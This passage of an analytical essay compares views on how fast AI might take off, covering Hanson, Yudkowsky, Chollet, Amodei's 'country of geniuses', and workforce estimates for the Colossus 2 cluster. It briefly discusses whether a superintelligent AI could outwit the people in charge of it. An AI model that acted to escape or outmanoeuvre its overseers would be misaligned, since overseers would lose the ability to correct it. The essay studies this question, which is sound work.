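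Hanson and Yudkowsky could not agree on a measure of progress either. Yudkowsky imagined a new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better. The new wolves will replace the old ones, but the same supply of prey will feed fewer of them, so anyone who counts wolves will see a decline. Hanson replied that he hoped Yudkowsky had other data to connect his theory to, because otherwise he couldn't see how anyone could have much confidence in it.

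No single comparison answers every question about takeoff. Farming and industry are reasonable guides to how much a whole economy can speed up, but much weaker guides to whether one project could pull ahead, because three jumps make a very short trend and neither farmers nor factory owners could redesign their own brains. Hanson and Yudkowsky both include the arrival of humans on their lists, but they draw opposite lessons from it, since Hanson credits shared culture and Yudkowsky credits better brains.

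### A brain in an octopus

Chollet's 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, starts from the claim that no brain is intelligent by itself. He holds that an octopus's intelligence is suited to being an octopus and a human's to being human, and he doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He adds that children who grow up in the wild do not develop human intelligence. He concludes that improving a brain without changing its body and surroundings would achieve little, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt doesn't increase its output. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

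Chollet supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without any patterns, and nobody lives in one. He uses the example of a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of another head as

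(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives a 5/6 chance of heads on the next throw. With enough throws, the rule's estimate approaches the bias of any coin, whereas a gambler who always assumes 73% heads does well only with coins that have about that bias. A person is more general still, and will also notice if heads and tails alternate. Generality comes in degrees, and humans have enough of it to walk on the Moon, but the theorem gives no reason to think they are as general as a mind can be.

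Chollet is still right that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings. Yudkowsky agrees, but asks how much it needs. If an AI can learn to use an octopus's body in three days, the need for experience hardly slows it down.

Chollet also points out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky thinks this is weak evidence, because all humans have brains of nearly the same size, speed and design. The cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that humans could not reach the Moon. His reply shows that the range of human intelligence does not set an upper limit on intelligence. It is less effective against Chollet's main claim, because Chollet could say that humans outdid chimpanzees by building up a culture.

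### Three days of Go

Chollet argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and other shared tools. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have known one language, with fewer than 5,000 words, and would never have learned to read. Since it takes a whole civilisation to create a superhuman AI, Chollet concluded that such an AI could not develop a better one, any more than an individual person could.

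Yudkowsky offers Go as a counterexample. Human players built up their knowledge of the game over centuries, and even the most talented person would lose to a professional if they had to work it all out alone. AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, began with a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero, which had a much simpler design and used no human games, reached a level far above any human player after three days of playing against itself.

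This disproves the general claim that a single system can't go further than a civilisation that has worked hard on the same problem. It is less clear how far the result applies to other problems. A computer can simulate Go perfectly and play millions of games without contact with the outside world, and every game has a clear result. In biology, by contrast, researchers have to wait for cells to grow. Programming and mathematics are more like Go, because machines can check many programs and proofs automatically. AI research involves a lot of programming, but it also needs large experiments that take time to run.

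Chollet's point about who creates AI also holds. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but it needed chips, mathematics and a team of engineers, all of which civilisation supplied. However, he did not show that a system with such origins must keep depending on everyone else for its next improvement.

The example also bears on Hanson's belief in small innovations. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he could change his view of intelligence if he saw big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. AlphaGo Zero is a good candidate for such an innovation, though only in the game of Go.

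### Bottlenecks

Chollet accepts that civilisation improves itself, but says that this has never caused an explosion. Empires use their conquests to conquer more, and investors reinvest their profits, yet sooner or later something else holds them back. As scientific knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and their fields become narrower. He describes scientific progress as linear, judging that physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before, and that mathematics was not advancing significantly faster in 2017 than in 1920.

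The economy has not grown linearly. By Hanson's count, world output has doubled ten times in the industrial era, making it about a thousand times larger. Yudkowsky wrote in the MIRI reply that even Hanson would have "a coughing fit" at the idea that all systems progress at a roughly linear pace. There have been bottlenecks throughout that growth, and people have mostly found ways around them.

Chollet has a better case on science. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that science had not been speeding up recently, and blamed bureaucracy. Another possible reason is that discoveries get harder to make. Hanson cites estimates from 1963 that the number of American engineers doubled every 10 years and the number of important discoveries every 20. If the two figures are comparable, it took four times as many people to make twice as many discoveries. Rising effort and rising difficulty might roughly cancel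 out, producing the steady progress that Chollet describes, but they would stop doing so if AI made the effort grow much faster.

Bottlenecks could still cancel most of the gains from extra effort. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but could do no new physics or biology experiments, AI might progress only 50 times as fast. He also guessed that giving today's researchers processors a thousand times faster would speed up progress at most fivefold. Even with such losses, a 50-fold speed-up would fit half a century of AI research into a year.

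## The view that one machine mind could outdo a civilisation

AI research could still be the joint work of many minds even at 50 times the old pace. Yudkowsky also thinks that a single machine could manage without other minds, and he made his fullest case for this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013). He thinks civilisations owe a great deal to having had a lot of time, and that having many people helps them surprisingly little. A computer can perform so many steps in sequence that it effectively has far more time than people do.

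### Thinking in long chains

People in the early twenty-first century can do things that would have seemed like magic in the eleventh. Yudkowsky attributes this mainly to a long series of discoveries that had to come one after another. Nobody could have invented the transistor before somebody discovered electricity. Serial depth is the number of steps that can happen in sequence in a given time, and extra workers can't replace it. He notes that Intel did not hire twice as many researchers to bring out new chips twice as fast.

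The human brain is shallow by this measure. Neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so a one-second thought can contain at most about a hundred steps that each depend on the one before. Neuroscientists call this the hundred-step rule. Billions of neurons can work at the same time during each step, which is how people recognise a face so quickly, but this does not increase the number of steps.

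| Process | Most steps in a row |
|---|---|
| One second of human thought | About 100 |
| One day of human thought | About 10 million |
| A conversation lasting 150,000 years, with a remark every five seconds | About 10¹² |
| One day on a 2013 processor | About 10¹⁴ |

A brain would need more than 30,000 years to take as many steps as that processor took in a day. This comparison overstates the processor's advantage, because one of its steps may be a single multiplication, while a step in the brain can involve billions of neurons. Still, a machine mind that made good use of even a small part of this depth could have an idea and build on it many times over before a human research group had finished discussing the first one. It would make some advances in days that have taken civilisations decades.

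Some research can't speed up like this because it has to wait for equipment. Yudkowsky concedes that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time. But most laboratories close at night so that their staff can sleep, which suggests to him that they lack thinking time more than instruments. He pictures a fast AI as a civilisation shut in a box with a slow internet connection, looking for quicker ways to act on the world. He suggests that if thought alone could predict the structure of proteins, tiny machines built from molecules might follow very soon.

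AlphaFold, a DeepMind system, largely solved that prediction problem for single proteins in 2020, but nobody has built the molecular machines. This suggests that a lot of slow laboratory work can remain after the thinking is done, though it doesn't refute him, because AlphaFold is not the general superintelligence he had in mind.

### Kasparov versus the World

Yudkowsky's evidence that people combine badly includes a chess game between Garry Kasparov and an internet crowd, which Arbital also cites. In June 1999 Microsoft invited anyone online to join a World Team against Kasparov, then the world champion. Kasparov played White and moved every two days. The team then had up to 24 hours to vote, and it played whichever move got the most votes. Four coaches, all strong players aged 14 to 19, each recommended a move. Microsoft (1999) counted more than 58,000 voters over the whole game, and about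 5,000 people voted on a typical move.

Most of the voters did little analysis. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, estimate that 90 to 95% of voters saw only the coaches' moves. (Peter Marko had worked for the team as a volunteer editor.) The serious discussion took place on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people emerged as regular and respected analysts. Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, was the coach who worked most closely with them. *Kasparov versus the World*, an essay by the physicist Michael Nielsen, describes the public "analysis tree" that she built, a branching record of possible moves and the best replies to them. The tree drew on the bulletin board and on several grandmasters, and it saved people from studying lines that others had already refuted.

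On move 10 the World Team surprised Kasparov with a queen move that attacked two pawns and that nobody had played in a recorded game. Krush had found it while looking at positions on an old pocket chess set and had studied it for over a week, according to *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999). Kasparov called it a great move. From then until move 50 the voters always followed Krush, even when the other three coaches disagreed. Kasparov gained the upper hand with an odd-looking king move on move 35, but after 50 moves each side had turned a pawn into a queen, and the position was a draw with perfect play.

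Then the team's organisation began to fail. On move 51 the vote narrowly went against Krush's choice, and some people boasted that they had stuffed the ballot. Another participant showed that he could produce 5% of a vote by himself. Computers have since worked out every position with so few pieces, and the game was still a draw after move 52, a poor choice that Marko and Haworth thought was probably crucial. The losing mistake was a pawn sacrifice on move 54. Krush and others on the bulletin board had recommended it, so careless voters were not to blame. The other three coaches preferred moves that would have held the draw. On move 58 an email failure delayed Krush's advice, and the voters chose a move that the analysts already knew would lose quickly. After Kasparov's 62nd move, four months into the game, 51% voted to resign.

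Yudkowsky accepts that the team played far better than its strongest members could have played alone, but he was impressed that about 5,000 brains, with some 10¹⁸ connections between neurons, lost to one brain with 10¹⁴. A team of AI copies could have shared the best player's skill and each analyst's full understanding of a position, whereas the humans had to explain themselves in words.

The contest was less lopsided than it looks from those numbers. If 20 people did most of the useful work, it was closer to 20 brains against one. Kasparov also had help from other strong players and chess programs, and he read the team's bulletin board during the game. Yudkowsky added a footnote admitting that this last point weakens the evidence substantially. One tournament player who commented on Nielsen's essay would have bet on three grandmasters, each clearly weaker than Kasparov, to beat him at one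 move a day. If that is right, small groups combine their skill rather well, and the next few thousand people add almost nothing.

Nielsen draws the opposite conclusion to Yudkowsky. He credits the team's strength to its organisation, and points out that the former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an earlier World Team that lacked it. Later games give each of them some support. Paul recalls in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that Viswanathan Anand beat a crowd of about 70,000 in 2024. The next year Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, could only draw with a crowd twice that size in a game that lasted six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). That crowd had five coaches, but TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that 35% voted on move five for a blunder that would have lost a piece, and that the sound move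 won by only 700 votes. The draw is hard to compare with the 1999 result because programs far stronger than Carlsen now run on an ordinary phone, and organisers can't easily stop voters from using them.

Chess is also an unusually bad test of what large groups can do. The team has to agree on one move, so it can't try twenty and keep the best, whereas research teams can follow rival ideas at the same time and drop the ones that fail. Every player sees the whole board, so the group has no scattered knowledge to combine, unlike in Hayek's tin market. Chess is better evidence about decisions a group has to make jointly, one after another.

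### What a civilisation wastes

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to humanity as a whole. If each of seven billion people has 10¹¹ neurons, and each neuron has a thousand connections and fires a hundred times a second, humanity performs roughly 10²⁶ operations a second. He thinks this figure is a very poor guide to what an AI would have to match.

Much of the loss comes from repeating mental work. People share ideas through speech, so every listener has to rebuild the thought, and each new scientist needs many years of schooling, whereas a developer can copy a trained AI. Most people are also not scientists, and scientists have to sleep and spend part of the working day on other things. Even when they concentrate, only some of the brain is working on the problem. Some scientists may never produce anything important, and bureaucracies can steer the good ones towards minor questions.

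Brains are also inefficient at tasks they did not evolve to do. Deep Rybka 3, a chess program of the time, was far stronger than Kasparov. It used 2.8 billion operations a second, less than a three-millionth of a crude estimate of the rate for one brain.

Yudkowsky did not put a number on most of these losses, but a rough example shows the scale. If ten thousand people each spend a quarter of their time looking for better AI algorithms, and each brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, together they supply 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, about a four-millionth of humanity's total. Some 25,000 modern AI chips can do as much arithmetic, and the largest AI companies own many more than that. This makes Yudkowsky's conclusion that a moderately well-funded project might simply buy enough computing power more plausible than it sounds. But those companies still employ researchers, so computing power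 is not enough without algorithms that use it well.

The ten thousand researchers also depend on people who make chips, run power stations and grow food. Yudkowsky expected Hanson to ask why AIs would not have to spend most of their effort supporting themselves, as humans do. He answered that an AI could earn money with a small part of its computing power. That works if one AI is well ahead of the rest, but many similar AIs would compete for the same jobs and push down the pay. His answer therefore partly assumes the local takeoff he is arguing for.

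Yudkowsky thinks science gains very little from extra scientists, and he blames mostly human failings, such as established scientists who never change their minds. He also wonders whether any organisation has room for only one to five "heroes", with everyone else sensing that the important roles are taken. An AI spread over more hardware might have none of these failings. But if extra scientists add little because each discovery has to wait for the last, or because problems keep getting harder, a large population of AIs would be held back in the same way. He admits that the sociology of science is not his field, and the hero theory is little more than a guess.

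### Stalling or breaking through

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that a machine that started to improve itself would probably either run out of improvements quickly or take off, because steady progress in between would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. In his 2013 report, he explained the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it.

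For an AI, *k* would be the size of the further improvement that each improvement makes possible. If the first is worth one unit and *k* stays the same, the total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

When *k* is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − *k*). A *k* of 0.5 doubles the original gain before the process stalls, and even a *k* of 0.9 only multiplies it by ten. When *k* is above 1, the sum has no limit.

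Yudkowsky calls an extreme form of the stall an "intelligence fizzle". In this case, *w* units of work yield only log(*w*) units of improvement. A million units of work then yield about 14, and reinvesting those 14 adds roughly a hundred-thousandth of a unit. He also describes a middle case in which *k* is only slightly above 1 and AI speeds up the world economy gradually, a view he attributes to Hanson. Yudkowsky expects a much higher *k* because an AI could redesign itself.

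But *k* may not stay constant. An AI might use up the easy improvements first, so that *k* starts above 1 and later falls below it. Its progress would then speed up at first and stall later, perhaps far beyond human ability or only a little beyond it.

A *k* above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff, either. In Fermi's reactor *k* was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late. With the same *k* and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that rewrites its own software might complete a round of improvement in hours, but one that needs new chip factories has to wait years. Yudkowsky saw this and compared the late neutrons to the time needed to build new equipment.

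Nobody knows how to calculate *k* for an AI. Fermi predicted which layer of uranium would start the reaction because he understood uranium, but Yudkowsky says nobody understands thinking nearly as well. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* complains that the debate about foom still has only rough arguments, whereas physicists, before testing an atomic bomb, calculated in detail the risk that it would set fire to the atmosphere.

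### Machines that are wide as well as deep

The biggest problem for Yudkowsky's case is how AI has advanced. In 2013 he expected progress to come mostly from better algorithms, and he thought it pointless to predict AI from the growth of computing power alone. Algorithms have improved a lot since then, but companies have also made language models more capable by training larger ones on more human writing with many more chips.

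These models get much of their power from doing many calculations at once. To choose each word, a language model passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which does an enormous number of multiplications in parallel. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers. If each layer counts as one step, GPT-3 picks a word in about as many steps as a person's brain can perform in sequence in a second.

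A model can think in longer chains by writing out its reasoning, because each new word starts another pass through its layers. At a hundred words a second, a model with a hundred layers takes 10,000 consecutive steps each second. That is a hundred times the rate of a neuron, but about 100,000 times slower than Yudkowsky's 2013 processor. So Yudkowsky was right that machines can think in longer chains than people, but the processor figure greatly exaggerates how much longer.

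Such models could still surpass the civilisation they learned from, but they need so much computing power that a small team is less likely to make a breakthrough in secret, because a huge data centre is expensive and hard to hide. Yudkowsky did allow for an AI that runs on a huge amount of hardware from the start. He thought its algorithms might be poor, which would give it more to gain from improving them. A breakthrough therefore remains possible, but it would probably come from one of the world's richest companies.

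### The view since 2025

Some people who share Yudkowsky's conclusion no longer base it on the kind of AI that companies now sell. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes revisits the older scenario in which a small team's system goes very quickly from unimpressive to superintelligent. He still expects a sharp, local takeoff, but from a new kind of AI that is far more powerful than language models and needs much less computing power. He takes the human brain as proof that such AI is possible, and thinks there is a fairly simple core of intelligence to discover.

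If Byrnes is right, today's models need so much computing only because they are inefficient. A better design could run on existing chips, without new factories. Much of the jump in capability could come from discovering that design, before the AI had redesigned anything. Byrnes doesn't commit to a takeoff of days, since even the right training plan takes time to run.

He also challenges people who expect gradual progress to say what would keep it gradual. If one ingredient is easy to get and makes a big difference, something else must be holding progress back, but *Foom & Doom 1* argues that this can't be true of every ingredient. Progress in language models is fairly clearly limited by the time and money needed for computing power and large experiments, but any answer for an AI that nobody has designed yet is a guess.

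His critics reply that a simple core could take years of research to get working. One expects that, once AIs match the best humans, ten times as much computing will raise their ability by only about 1.2 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the middle of a group to its top ninth. Others who think computing power will drive progress expect takeoff to last six months to a few years. Another comment on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that about as much computation as a brain does in a lifetime cost $200,000 in 2025 and would cost around $30,000 five years later. Cheap experiments help somebody find a new design, but they also help rivals copy it, which makes a lasting lead less likely.

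Byrnes's version is harder to test than Yudkowsky's because it concerns a different kind of AI, and the record of language models provides little evidence about that either way. In 2026 Liron Shapira interviewed Byrnes again, after being surprised by how capable and friendly Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code had become. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, Byrnes still expected the next generation of AI to be different in kind and still thought a disaster likely.

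Yudkowsky's own warnings may now depend less on a sudden takeoff. Some readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, say its main argument works without one. Others answer that developers would have only one chance to make a superintelligence safe if it arrived suddenly, and might have several if it didn't. A commenter on *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* similarly argues that slow progress near human level would make it less certain that an AI could outwit the people in charge of it, and might give them a warning first.

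## The view that a cluster of AI copies would be a fast civilisation

A fast takeoff could come from many copies of an AI working together, without any one mind that outthinks everybody else. Suppose Hanson and Chollet are right that progress comes from large communities whose members build on each other's work. Human communities of this kind grow slowly, but once one AI can do a researcher's job, the owner of a large cluster could start a million copies and have a research community the same day. People who hold this view accept the comparison with a civilisation and expect a fast takeoff because of it.

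### A country in a data centre

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called such a cluster a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Each copy would outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields, use a computer as a remote worker does, and work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Training such a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the cluster that trained it could then run millions of copies. Amodei expected clusters of that size by about 2027 and estimated that each copy would work roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a human.

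The speed figure is based on how fast models read and write. Models at the time could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. If a page has 500 words, they wrote about 1,500 words a minute, far faster than anyone types. But a language model does much of its thinking by writing, whereas people mostly think without writing. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* takes 380 words a minute as the speed of human thought, which would make the model only about four times as fast.

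Amodei returned to the idea in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagined a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, and asked what a national security adviser should make of it. He wrote that AI can work hundreds of times faster than people, but assumed the country would take only ten actions for every human one, and didn't explain the difference. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, predicts that a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power. That would also be equivalent to 50 million workers at human speed.

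Amodei's geniuses would still have to wait for experiments. He compared them to air force pilots, who are little use once the planes run out. In biology he expected 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, partly because many discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He was very sceptical of a century of progress in a single year, though open to a thousand years in five to ten. The rates are similar, but he thought some experiments take a fixed time however many run at once, and a fixed delay takes up a much larger share of one year than of ten.

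He has come to expect more from AI's work on AI research. In 2024 he expected this work to have a smaller effect than people might imagine. By January 2026, AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, and he thought one generation of models might build the next on its own within a year or two. With that feedback, a large workforce of AI copies could produce an intelligence explosion.

### Firms that can copy their best people

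*What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes one way a country of geniuses could be organised. Companies struggle to hire excellent engineers and spend years training them. If Google's best engineer were an AI, Google could have a million copies, each with the same judgement and the unwritten knowledge that people normally pick up on the job. Google could spread the cost of training across all the copies, so it would make sense to give the original the equivalent of several doctorates. It could also copy a team that already worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

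Patel thinks copying would change management even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, learns about the company from filtered reports and can't personally supervise 200,000 employees. Copies of an AI Pichai could fill all 30,000 middle-management posts and review every change to the company's software. A central copy, "mega-Sundar", would send out specialised copies and absorb what they learned through written summaries, direct exchange of the numbers inside the models, or edits to its own weights. Patel suggests Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing power for this one job.

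Part of Hayek's case against central planning would not apply to such a firm, because the person on the spot would be a copy of the planner. Human companies may already be moving a little in this direction. Amodei repeats a suggestion by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that Walmart and Uber know enough about their customers to understand them better than any decentralised process could. But firms also use prices to judge whether their plans are any good. Patel accepts an argument by the writer Gwern Branwen that internal planning drifts from reality without an outside measure of success, such as profit and loss. He therefore doubts that one firm must end up as the whole economy, although he expects firms to become much larger.

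Branwen also argues that companies have never set off an explosion because an exceptional company can't reproduce. It consists of people, and its culture fades as they leave. An AI firm could copy itself, try variations and keep the best. This is one of the few proposed differences between companies and AI that doesn't require the AI to be cleverer than the people it replaces. Patel gives his whole picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

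### What digital minds can do

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones, all of which grow with more computing power:

- AI can take in and put out information faster. Today's language models can read several books in seconds.
- It can think faster on better hardware, through longer chains of steps or more parallel work.
- It can have a much larger working memory, and it has already memorised large parts of the internet.
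- It can move to another computer, perhaps even while it is running.
- Its owner can copy it exactly, memories included, or pause it and start it again later.
- Many instances can learn from what happens to one of them, for example by replaying a recording.

Copying and shared experience matter most for a civilisation, since faster thinking and a bigger memory would help a single machine mind just as much. Shared experience has limits, though. Genewein and colleagues note that a recording of somebody else's decisions doesn't always contain enough information about cause and effect to learn from.

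People cooperate mostly by talking, and speech carries only roughly 40 bits of information a second, with little variation between languages. In the newest racks of AI chips, each chip can send about 7 trillion bits a second to its neighbours, almost 200 billion times as many.

That ratio is a poor guide to how well copies would work together, because the fast links mostly connect the chips running a single copy, while separate copies usually exchange text. An agent that writes 30 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word) sends at most about 500 bits a second, perhaps ten times the rate of speech. Copies have a larger advantage in reading, since a million of them can each read the same long report within seconds. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI organisations might therefore need fewer layers of management, because an AI chief executive could more or less literally talk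 to every employee.

Copies that exchanged internal numbers directly could communicate much faster than in text, but they might not understand each other any better. Patel mentions that a narrow channel may be useful because it makes the sender work out what matters. Genewein and colleagues cite N. Lawrence's similar argument that humans form deep models of the world and of each other because they can communicate so little.

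### One brain and one cluster

SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, a cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, that Anthropic also uses. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses satellite images and a company filing to estimate the cluster's size at 440,000 chips or more in August 2026.

| | One human brain | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations a second | About 10¹⁵ (estimates commonly run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷) | Up to 2.2 × 10²¹ |
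| Power | About 20 watts | About 946 million watts |

Nobody can measure the brain's computation directly. Epoch AI uses an estimate of 10¹⁵, which it calls highly uncertain, while Yudkowsky gets 10¹⁶ by counting neurons and connections. The right figure depends on how much of a neuron's activity is useful computation rather than biological housekeeping.

If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations per second, the middle estimate, Colossus 2 can do as much arithmetic as 2.2 million brains. The full range of estimates gives anything from 22,000 to 220 million brains. For the same amount of arithmetic, the cluster uses about 20 times as much power as a brain at the middle estimate, but less than a brain at the lowest one. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the cluster's total capacity above the 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average. Such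 capacity estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time, so the cluster's power is known far more precisely than the brain's computation.

Even a precise figure for the brain's computing power wouldn't be enough to calculate how many workers a cluster could replace, because AI software may use computation much more or much less efficiently than a brain does. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's digital workforce in October 2025, dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a brain gave about 100,000 workers. Counting tokens gave about 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

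### How many workers would fit

Epoch AI converted the tokens OpenAI's models write into a number of human workers by comparing them with the tokens a person would need to do the same work. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute, an hour of thought comes to about 30,000 tokens. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a programming task that takes a person an hour, so each of its tokens seemed to accomplish less than a token of human thought.

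The same method works for Colossus 2. If *C* is the number of chips, *a* the number of agents each chip can serve at once, *s* the tokens each agent writes per second and *T* the tokens needed for an hour of human work, the number of workers is

*W* = 3,600 × *C* × *a* × *s* / *T*

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports a test of *a* that replays recorded sessions of programming agents to find how many a system can serve before they become too slow. The chip maker NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per chip for its GB300, running the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at a minimum of 30 tokens a second. About three-quarters of the chips in Colossus 2 are GB300s, and the rest are slightly older.

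With 440,000 chips, the cluster could serve about 25 million agents at once, which together would write 2.7 trillion tokens an hour. If an hour of human work takes 300,000 tokens, roughly the middle of the range for GPT-5, that is the output of 9 million people. Because the cluster runs around the clock, it could do the work of 27 million people on eight-hour shifts each day, compared with the 2.1 million people who work for the world's largest employer.

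Several of these assumptions are generous. The calculation gives the whole site to one model and ignores the time agents spend waiting for their tools. NVIDIA tuned the system for the test. Artificial Analysis also lists the minimum speed as 20 tokens a second, which would cut the answer to 6 million. A tenfold error in any one assumption would matter much more:

| Assumption | Value for 0.9 million workers | Value for 9 million | Value for 91 million |
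|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 44,000 | 440,000 | 4.4 million |
| Agents per chip | About 6 | 57.5 | 575 |
| Tokens per second per agent | 3 | 30 | 300 |
| Tokens per hour of human work | 3 million | 300,000 | 30,000 |

Changes of this size are quite possible. Each of NVIDIA's previous-generation chips could serve only 1.4 agents in the same test. For its next generation, NVIDIA advertises up to 30 times as much output per megawatt when agents run at 160 tokens a second. If an AI needed no more tokens than a person does, the last figure would fall to 30,000.

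Colossus 2 could do the work of only about 900 people if all four assumptions were ten times too optimistic, and of 91 billion if all were ten times too pessimistic. Unrelated errors usually cancel out in part, so four tenfold errors would typically combine to a factor of about a hundred, giving a range of 90,000 to 900 million workers. The estimate is a very poor forecast, but three of the assumptions would have to be ten times too optimistic for the cluster's workforce to be as small as the combined staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI put at about 10,000 in 2025.

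Speed is a bigger problem for the idea of a fast civilisation. An agent that writes 30 tokens a second needs almost three hours to write the 300,000 tokens that correspond to an hour of human work, so each of the 9 million workers would be slower than a person. At 300 tokens a second, the same work would take 17 minutes, but each chip could then serve far fewer agents. A cluster therefore has to trade the number of agents against their speed, while Amodei's figures assume a good deal of both. With 2026 hardware and this model, Colossus 2 would look more like a large civilisation than a fast one, which matters for research in which each step has to wait for the one before.

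### Ten times more every year

Today's population matters less to this view than how quickly it could grow. Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends from the past decade. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together these give the growth of effective compute:

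1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to a factor of 10 a year. Over ten years, that compounds to 10¹⁰, so for every AI instance that can run today, ten billion could run in a decade, more than the number of people alive.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect faster growth in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They calculate that the "AI population" could grow 25-fold a year, because the amount of hardware for running models grows about 2.5-fold and the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold. Human research effort grows by only about 4% a year. If the two kinds of effort were ever equal and these rates continued, total research effort would be 13 times as large a year later. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of technological progress could happen in less than ten years.

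Recent figures fit the trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with the 3.75-fold growth that the first two of DeepMind's factors would give. But small differences in the growth rate compound. Over ten years, fivefold annual growth would produce about ten million instances for each one today, a thousand times fewer than tenfold growth would.

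The spending trend looks the hardest to continue. If spending keeps growing 2.5 times a year, it will be about 9,500 times as high in ten years. Colossus 2 cost around $36 billion, and 9,500 times that is roughly three times what the world now produces in a year. Spending could reach that level only if AI had already made the economy far larger. Genewein and colleagues allow for this limit and calculate that, even if spending stopped growing, the cost of running a fixed job would fall at least fourfold a year. After ten years, a job that costs a billion dollars in computing today would cost less than a thousand, so the population could still grow about a million-fold on the same budget.

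### What a head count leaves out

AI copies that match human workers' output per hour may still lack their judgement. Epoch AI counted workers only on tasks that AI could already do, and warned that humans could still do many things that AI couldn't, however much computing power it used. Nine million AI workers could each fix a program within an hour without knowing which program is worth writing. Amodei and Patel avoid this problem by assuming an AI that already has the judgement, so their argument is about what would happen once such an AI exists, not how soon it will arrive.

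Large numbers of copies already do well on work that a computer can check. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's AI produced in one batch, many with machine-checkable proofs, and a 500,000-line program that AI translated into another programming language in under two weeks. But research also involves choices that nobody can check quickly, such as which experiment to run next. Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement could stall if developers can't find fast, reliable ways to evaluate systems that are better than people. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so a second copy may miss the same mistake the first one missed.

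DeepSeek V4 Pro is cheap to serve, but the first AI that can replace a researcher may cost more to run because it is much larger or needs to think for much longer. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that all the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents using the best models, or billions using efficient open ones. But the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a model that costs a hundred times too much to run in large numbers would become affordable in less than two years. High running costs would then delay the country of geniuses without preventing it, although by then its owner might want a newer and more expensive model.

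Running the workers would also compete with their experiments for chips. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a cluster running 9 million workers would have no chips left for training. If 6% of Colossus 2's computing power went to running workers, the share in AI 2027's forecast, the cluster could run about 550,000 of them. That is still 55 times the combined staff of the leading AI companies in 2025, but research would speed up by much less than 55 times if extra researchers bring diminishing returns.

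## The view that the next leap will be social and shared with humans

The fifth view also expects a society to make the next leap, but this one includes people, whereas nine million AI workers in one data centre would have little need of human colleagues. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make this case in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay published in *Science*. All three work with a Google research team called Paradigms of Intelligence. They think the usual picture of the singularity, in which one giant mind keeps improving itself, is almost certainly wrong.

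### Primates, scribes and agents

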